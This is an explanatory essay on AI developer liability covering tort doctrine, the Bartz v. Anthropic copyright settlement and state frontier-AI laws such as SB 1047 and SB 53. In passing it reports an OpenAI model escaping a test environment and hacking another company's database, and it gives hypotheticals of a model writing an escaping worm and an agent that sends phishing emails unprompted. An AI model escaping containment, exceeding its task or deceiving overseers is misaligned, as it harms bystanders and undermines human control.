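# Whether legal liability for AI developers targets the inputs or the harms

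## Where in an AI model's life the law can attach liability

AI developer liability is the law under which a company that builds an AI model may have to pay for wrongs connected with it. Most of this law is older than AI. In the United States, the largest part is tort law, which is made mostly by judges in each state and lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully injures them. The rest includes copyright law, consumer law and a few recent statutes on AI.

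Legislators and scholars disagree about whether developers should be liable for how they build a model or for the injuries it later causes. Liability for how a model is built could depend on where the data came from, what the staff tested and what they wrote down. The choice matters for safety because a company will produce documents if it expects to pay for missing ones, whereas liability for injuries gives it a reason to prevent them or to make them hard to trace.

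### From the first data to the first injury

A company building a general-purpose chatbot begins by collecting text, most of it from the internet, and often adds synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Legal claims can already arise at this stage. If employees download books from a pirate library, the rights holders can sue over the copying, as authors did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which settled. People whose personal details appear in the data may have privacy claims. Mark Geistfeld, who helps lead the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, observed in 2024 that the first lawsuits over chatbots were largely about copyright and privacy.

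The next stage is training, which Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article. The model starts as a huge array of more or less random numbers, called weights. A learning algorithm feeds in part of a sentence, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. After a great many repetitions the guesses become reliable, and further training on good answers turns the model into an assistant. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, an injury can't be traced to a particular line.

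A model can cause injuries before its developer has any customers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical in which researchers ask an unreleased model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. A similar incident occurred in July 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, when an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database.

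Before release, the company runs capability evaluations to measure what the model can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. It also runs propensity evaluations to measure how often the model does something undesirable, such as encouraging a suicidal user. Ordinarily no outsider can sue merely because the company skipped a test or failed to record the results, but a legislature can change that. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable once harm has occurred.

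The company can then release the model through a website or programming interface, keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. On its own servers it can watch for misuse, cut off users and correct faults, but it can do none of this with copies that other people have downloaded. A programming interface can also log who used the model and how, so the victim of a cyberattack has some chance of showing that this particular model helped the attacker. This is much harder to prove with downloaded weights. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives a developer a reason to choose the more dangerous form of release.

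Once people are using the model, the more familiar claims arise, over bad advice, fraud, defamation and death. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the judges treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

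### Triggers, fault and claimants

Three kinds of event along this path can trigger liability. Input liability arises from how the developer obtained training data or other materials, whether or not the model later injures anyone. A developer breaches a process duty by failing to do or record something the law requires while building the model, such as testing it or publishing a safety framework. Harm liability arises only when someone is injured and can trace the injury to the developer.

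Lawyers already keep some of these apart. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence American courts, has limited its AI project to bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, privacy and defamation to separate projects. This division doesn't match the triggers exactly, since a chatbot defames someone when it is used, long after its data was collected.

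A liability rule must also specify what the claimant has to prove about fault and who may sue. The claimant may have to prove that the developer was careless, that the product was defective, or neither. Rights holders sue over inputs, while a public official, such as a state attorney general, usually enforces process duties. Injured people and their families bring most harm claims, but states bring them too. Florida, for example, has sued OpenAI, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) discusses that case alongside the earlier litigation over social media.

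Whether a developer is held liable depends partly on who can bring the claim. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, van der Merwe and colleagues note, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who developed it. Election interference may damage a whole society without giving any one voter an injury to sue over. In such cases, a rule that relies on private claimants will not hold the developer liable, however strict the rule is.

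### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for injury caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused a loss. A company that releases a chatbot without checking how it responds to suicidal users could be negligent if one of them dies after following its advice. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. If a developer ignored a common industry practice, or violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, judges often treat this as strong evidence of negligence.

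In negligence law, the general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, but it applies to purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under current doctrine, the customer would probably have no negligence claim against anyone.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* explains it with the example of a neighbour's dog. If the dog gets through the fence and damages a car, the neighbour pays, however good the fence was. Courts also apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Under such a rule, a developer whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network would pay for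 the damage even if the developer had run every known test. Courts are reluctant to add activities to this category, so applying strict liability to AI would probably require a statute.

Product liability falls between the two. It is the liability of those who make or sell a product for injury caused by a defect in it. An influential 1965 formulation, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, holds a seller liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement sorts defects into three kinds:

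- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. One customer's copy of a model might reach them corrupted, with its safety filter missing.
- A design defect is a flaw that every copy shares. Under the 1998 text, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk; some courts ask instead what consumers expect. An example would be a companion chatbot for teenagers that keeps up a romantic role-play after the user mentions suicide, when the developer could easily have made it stop.
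- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings, as when a company sells a medical chatbot without saying that it often gets children's doses wrong.

Most complaints about AI behaviour will concern design or warnings, because every user of a model normally gets the same weights. This makes product liability less strict than it sounds, since deciding whether a reasonable alternative design existed is close to deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. A claimant still has to identify a defect because, as Open Casebook notes, products that work exactly as they should can injure people.

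Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but no state's courts have clearly resolved the question for software. Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not cover a model that escapes during testing or weights stolen from a badly secured server, though negligence law can cover both.

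Almost every harm claim also depends on causation, the link between what the defendant did and what the claimant suffered. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened anyway. If a hacker could have written the same malicious code without the chatbot's help, the chatbot's developer didn't cause the attack.

A claimant who wins may receive one or more kinds of damages. Compensatory damages cover actual loss. A user who followed a chatbot's wrong dosage advice could recover the hospital bill, lost wages and compensation for pain. Punitive damages are an additional sum that punishes especially bad conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. Executives who read a test report showing that their model urges teenagers to harm themselves, and release it unchanged, would risk punitive damages. Statutory damages are sums that the law sets per violation, and the claimant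 need not prove any loss. A developer that unlawfully copied ten thousand books could owe a set amount for each one, even if no author lost a sale. Statutory damages are possible outside copyright too. A 2026 Florida bill proposed letting minors and their guardians sue companion-chatbot operators for up to $10,000 per violation.

### Copying a book and skipping a test

Punishing inputs or process and punishing harm are not fully separate, because negligence requires both a failure in the process and an injury. To win a negligence suit over a death, a family has to examine the developer's process, including its test plans, launch dates and internal objections. A developer is not liable in negligence if it was careless but no one was hurt, or if it was careful but its model still hurt someone.

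Copying a pirated book and skipping a safety test are both process failures, but they can create liability at different times. A developer who copies a pirated book wrongs its author immediately, and the author's claim is complete even if the developer never trains a model on the book or the model is perfectly safe. Skipping a safety test raises the chance that somebody will be injured later. Unless a statute requires the test, nobody can claim damages until that injury happens.

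If a developer skips a test and the model later injures someone, the claimant must prove both that the developer should have run the test and that running it would have led the developer to find the fault and then fix it or hold the model back. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks this will often be impossible. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, without being told to, sends phishing emails and steals identities. The victims would need to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and with current knowledge of how models work, there may be none to name.

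Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed this requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a court may find that the negligence caused it. On that reasoning, skipping a suicide-risk test could be enough to link the developer to a suicide. The reply is persuasive for injuries that closely match the missing test, but less so for Weil's phishing agent, because it isn't obvious which test the developer should have run.

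A legislature can avoid the causation problem by making the test compulsory, so that skipping it is itself a violation. But the developer is then typically liable to the state, and the penalty need not be related to the harm at stake.

### How much safety is worth paying for

Economists who study liability mostly care about how it affects behaviour before anyone is hurt. The aim is for a developer to spend on safety until the next dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss counts as $1 million. Left alone, a developer will tend to stop spending too early, because much of the harm falls on other people. Weil stresses the position of bystanders. Someone whose identity an AI agent steals was never a customer, so they can't switch to a competitor as a dissatisfied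 user can.

Input liability does little to serve this aim. The amount a developer owes for pirated books depends on the books, and is the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Harm liability fits the aim better in principle because the amount owed grows with the damage, although a company can't pay more than it owns.

Under negligence, a court decides how much care was reasonable and makes the developer pay if it took less. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes and has to decide for itself which precautions are worth taking. Weil prefers strict liability because courts in negligence cases tend to ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects them to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a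 company used standard safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees on the law, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same reasoning to releasing a model. Another objection, an economic one, is that developers don't collect all the benefits of what they build, so making them bear all the costs could push them to withhold useful functions, such as answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

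Both rules can also discourage the safety work they are meant to encourage. If a test reveals a danger, future claimants can use it as evidence of causation and to show that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested in 2024 that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, count such work as evidence of care, or move to strict liability for some risks. By 2026 Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, had come to see strict liability as at best a partial solution, because punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. Ramakrishnan was calling for regulators or independent experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate.

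## Bartz v. Anthropic: paying for how the training data was obtained

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated books. This is almost purely input liability, since the authors who sued did not allege that Claude had injured anyone or even shown a user any passage from their books. One of their lawyers, quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery.

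### How Anthropic got its books

Developers value books as training data because they contain long stretches of carefully edited prose. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic collected them. In early 2021, Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Engineers first compared the two libraries and took only the books they did not already have, according to the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

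Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became wary of training on its pirated copies for legal reasons, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Instead, the company bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper.

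In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued.

### Three kinds of copy

Anthropic claimed fair use, a rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup disagreed and weighed three groups of copies separately.

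| | Copies used in training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup reasoned that Anthropic had used the books in training to map statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a model could write something new. The authors objected that such models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He found the scans fair on the narrower ground that each one replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned.

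Alsup found that fair use did not justify the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided never to train on, and each download replaced a copy the company could have bought. He wrote that buying the same book later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for writers, describes the ruling as protecting training on legally acquired books. Alsup's holding on training was broader, since he found the use fair without limiting it to purchased books. But he treated downloading pirated books as a separate wrong, and doubted that any later use could justify pirating a book that was for sale. In practice, a developer who follows the ruling needs a lawful copy under either reading.

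Alsup wrote that the authors "challenge only the inputs, not the outputs". Anthropic had added filters to stop Claude from reproducing protected text for users, and Alsup noted that the authors could bring a different case if those filters failed.

Other judges need not agree with Judge Alsup about training. In a parallel case against Meta, also in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company but took the danger of market flooding much more seriously. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors suing Meta have since asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings on the question.

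### Why the arithmetic led to a settlement

Three writers suing over a handful of books posed little threat to Anthropic, but in July 2025 Alsup turned their case into a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Anthropic objected that matching millions of files to their owners would be extremely difficult. The job was made easier by catalogues Anthropic had obtained, which listed the titles, authors and ISBNs (standard book numbers) of the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup certified a class for those two libraries but not for Books3, for which the company had only some of this information.

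The class covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, because US law allows statutory damages only for those books. That left 482,460 works, roughly a tenth of the five million distinct titles in Anthropic's own estimate of its potential liability.

Statutory damages run from $200 to $150,000 per work. The law reserves the lowest amounts for infringers who had no reason to know better, and anything above $30,000 for wilful infringement. The ordinary minimum is $750. Multiplying by the size of the class gives these totals:

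| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement, before costs) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion |

The plaintiffs had a good argument for wilfulness, since Mann knew that the libraries were pirated. But a defendant may want to settle even if it doesn't expect the worst outcome. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw a 90% chance that a jury would award the minimum of $750 per work and a 10% chance that it would award $30,000, a fifth of the maximum. The expected award would be about $1.8 billion, more than the company agreed to pay.

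An average also understates the pressure to settle, because it doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy. In his fair use ruling, Alsup put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so a verdict of $14.5 billion could have ruined the company. A defendant who appeals must ordinarily post a bond to stop the winner from collecting in the meantime. The Recorder, a legal newspaper, quoted the lawyer Avery Williams in July 2025 as predicting that the potential damages might soon be large enough to make Anthropic want to settle.

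Anthropic made much the same complaint in a petition to the federal appeals court, arguing that the class put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle whatever the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Alsup had already refused to let the size of the damages block the class. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) explains that he relied on precedent that blocking a class on that ground would undermine the purpose of class actions.

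That reasoning is persuasive, because the lawyers for the class valued their time at about $27 million, and no author would spend close to that to recover at most $150,000 for a book. Without a class action, Anthropic would have paid nothing for most of the downloading.

The settlement still bears little relation to what the authors lost. The law firm Benesch suggested that a court might measure actual damages partly by what Anthropic later paid for printed copies. At $15 a book, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole class would have lost about $7 million, around 1/200 of the settlement.

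The authors also had reason to settle, because a $72 billion verdict might not have survived. The appeals court might have broken up the class, and judges have warned that an enormous statutory award to a large class could violate the defendant's right to due process.

### The settlement and the appeals

The two sides signed a term sheet in August 2025, before the trial planned for December. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works.

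Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup's description of what class members were giving up. They surrendered claims "broadly related to past AI inputs", meaning claims over the pirating and copying of listed books up to the point where a model produces output. They "do not give up claims about past AI outputs", or about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards. If Claude had recited a chapter of someone's novel to a user in 2024, the author could still sue over it.

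Most of the appeals concern lawyers' fees. The class lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, and Martínez-Olguín cut this to about $101.5 million to avoid a windfall. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, law firms outside the official class team filed two appeals in August 2026. A class member filed another on August 31, twelve days after the deadline, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports that both law-firm appeals challenge only the fees. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World pointed out that, under the settlement agreement, a fee-only appeal does not delay payments to authors.

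PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that in September both sides agreed the settlement had taken effect, provided that no court allows a late appeal to go ahead. The Authors Guild expected the first payments, of $2,203.56 per work or about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23. The rest was to follow once Anthropic made its final deposit, due within 30 days of its stock market listing that month. A publisher that still holds rights to a book usually takes half.

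The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time. A group of authors who opted out is suing Anthropic separately, and the two sides have agreed to hold a mediation session by June 14, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). At the statutory maximum, damages for 1,802 works would total $270 million.

### What the payment rewards

As with input liability in general, the amount Anthropic owed depended on the books, not on how safe Claude was. Anthropic owed this amount even though it represented in the settlement that no LibGen or PiLiMi data was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially.

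The settlement gives developers a reason to pay for copies. Spread over all five million or so titles, including the many that earned their owners nothing, $1.5 billion comes to about $300 a book, far more than a used paperback costs. Anthropic hired Turvey to find a new supply of books six months before the authors sued, so the prospect of liability seems to have changed its conduct before any judge had ruled. When the company stopped training on pirated copies, its models took a "performance hit", in the words of the internal record, and it looked for books good enough to make up for it. Anthropic accepted a weaker model, at least for a while, to reduce its legal risk. A rule aimed at dangerous behaviour would need to get the same response from developers.

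The case gives AI developers less reason to license books than the headline figure suggests. Under Alsup's ruling, buying a second-hand copy is enough, and the author earns nothing from that sale. A licence is still worth having for material that isn't on sale, or as protection in case another judge takes a stricter view of training.

The incentive to keep records is also mixed. Someone who relies on fair use has to prove it, and Alsup held gaps in Anthropic's evidence against the company. A developer that obtained its data lawfully therefore benefits from records showing where each file came from. But Anthropic's catalogues helped the authors identify the books it had taken. A developer that obtained its data unlawfully could conclude that it should have kept fewer records, much as the fear of creating evidence can discourage safety testing.

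It is hard to tell how far other developers have changed their data collection since the settlement, because few publish a list of what they train on and California's training-data disclosure law requires only a summary. Some licensing deals have followed litigation. For example, Universal Music settled its suit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and the two announced a licensed service. But labels and AI companies had other reasons to make deals, so these can't be attributed to Bartz alone.

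Its influence on claimants is clearer. In September 2025 record companies suing Suno, another AI music company, added an allegation that it had ripped songs from YouTube. In January 2026 music publishers filed a new suit against Anthropic over songs they said it had obtained by BitTorrent, the file-sharing method Mann had used for LibGen. Both groups had noticed that a claim about how a developer got its data can be easier to win than one about how it used the data. Anthropic still cites Alsup's ruling as establishing that training on books is fair use.

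### Whether cleaner data makes a safer model

Supporters of input liability can reply that some data is dangerous in itself, so controlling a model's training data also controls the harm the model causes. Child abuse images are the strongest example. A suit over xAI's chatbot, Grok, alleges that it was trained on such images. If the allegation is true, the wrong began before Grok answered any requests, because the images record the abuse of real children and possessing them is a crime. Training on them may also make a model better at producing new ones.

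The risk extends beyond one company. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand known abuse images among the links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. A developer can look for such material by hashing each file, which turns it into a short code, and comparing that code with the codes of known images. Anthropic used the same technique to identify books. It also used its catalogues to find duplicates, because a model trained on a text many times tends to memorise it. A company with a system for tracking books therefore already has part of what it needs to remove more dangerous material.

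Filtering has limits even here, because an image generator trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two. The developer still has to control what the finished model produces.

A larger problem with using this reply to defend copyright suits is that they give developers no particular reason to look for dangerous content. A company responding only to Bartz would delete a pirated cookbook and keep a lawfully purchased manual on explosives. Copyright liability depends on who owns the material, so any safety benefit is incidental. Input liability can reduce harm when legislators attach it to material that makes a model dangerous, as the law on child abuse images does.

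### Violations without injury in privacy law

Privacy law offers a close parallel to the damages calculation in *Bartz*. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get consent before it collects fingerprints or face scans. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the suit even though nobody had stolen or misused the print, holding that a violation of the boy's rights under the statute was enough without further injury.

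As in Bartz, a small sum per violation can add up to an enormous total when a company repeats the violation automatically. In 2023 the same court held that a new claim arises each time a company scans a worker's finger without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion. The Illinois legislature amended the statute the following year to allow only one recovery per person.

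Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-recognition service, and people whose faces were in it sued under the Illinois law and others. Clearview did not have the cash for a large settlement, so the settlement gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million at the valuation the parties used. A federal judge in Chicago approved it in March 2025. A group of state attorneys general had objected, partly because the settlement did little to stop the conduct at issue in the lawsuit. It also gave the class an awkward interest in Clearview's success, since their stake gains value if the company sells more face recognition.

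Anthropic had far more money, but the parties in Bartz also had to consider what it could pay. They divided the $1.5 billion settlement into four instalments and tied the timing of the later ones partly to the company's fundraising.

### Deleting the data or the model

A court or regulator can also order a company to destroy what it obtained unlawfully. In Bartz, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies, apart from scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, an article on ClassAction.org. One objector wanted the AI models deleted too, but Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection as beyond the scope of the settlement. The demand would have been hard to win at trial, because Alsup had already found the training lawful.

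Deleting a model is a much heavier penalty than deleting files. Training spreads the influence of each document across the model's weights, so engineers have no reliable way to remove a single book afterwards. The surest remedy is to discard the model and train another without the disputed data. The US Federal Trade Commission required the deletion of models on a smaller scale in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times also asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

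A threat like this can work on a company with little cash, because it puts the company's most valuable asset at risk. The more valuable the model, the more the developer can lose through careless data collection. The size of that loss reflects the model's danger only when the unlawful data is what makes the model dangerous, as it may be with child abuse images. Even then, the order has to come before the developer publishes the weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

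## California's SB 1047 and the laws passed instead: from penalties for harm to penalties for missing documents

Unlike Anthropic's settlement, state laws on frontier AI address the dangers of the models, but they mostly tie penalties to documents. California's SB 1047 would have reserved its largest penalties for violations that hurt someone or posed an imminent threat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that fine developers for failing to publish a safety plan, report an incident or follow their own plan.

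### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

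Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing the model or deploying it internally. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney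 general.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model, which would have helped victims of cyberattacks prove causation. Neither California's later law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement.

### When the penalties applied

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Harm short of catastrophe, such as an injury to one person, was enough. An earlier version would have let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred, but Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion.

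SB 1047 combined process duties with liability for harm, but the maximum penalty depended on the cost of the model, not on the damage. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million, whether the violation caused a broken arm or a $500 million blackout. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which might have narrowed the gap between what the developer paid and the harm done. If nobody was hurt, a court could still order the developer to comply.

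To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully staff had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. These factors were not conclusive, so a well-written protocol would not have been a complete defence.

The California Legislature also anticipated that developers might try to avoid paying, for example by putting their riskiest model in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing. A court could make affiliated companies pay too if the group had unreasonably arranged its structure to limit liability and this would prevent the state from collecting. Developers could not use their terms of service to shift the liability to customers.

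### The arguments and the veto

Supporters wanted the state to act before a disaster. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn of risks as serious as human extinction. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

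Injury suits alone are weak protection against disasters of this size. No company can pay more than it owns, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. These limits are a good argument for imposing duties before release.

Many in Silicon Valley strongly opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, which argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Supporters of open-weight models objected that developers can't control how others use downloaded weights. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which would have been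 hardest for companies that publish their weights. Developers' loss of control over published weights is a good reason to impose this burden on the most dangerous models.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

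Newsom was right that the bill could miss dangerous small models. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would still not have covered a cheap model trained from scratch to design viruses. But this is a reason to cover more models rather than leave the largest ones unregulated.

Newsom did not criticise the penalties for harm, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped those penalties.

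### What three states enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, tried to carry out their recommendations in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in 2026. The act gives rulemaking power to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

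The main terms come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, they come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
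| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework (large developers); a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit (large developers) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
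| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can an injured person sue under the law? | No; only the attorney general can recover the fine | No, expressly ruled out | No, expressly ruled out |

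All three laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

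A large developer's framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers.

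California and New York define a reportable incident narrowly. A developer whose model weights are stolen, for example, has to report the theft only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The narrower definition leaves out many near misses, perhaps including the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026. Assuming nobody was physically hurt, California law would have required OpenAI to report the escape only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and had materially raised catastrophic risk. Reporting is a process duty, but developers will mostly have to report only after an injury.

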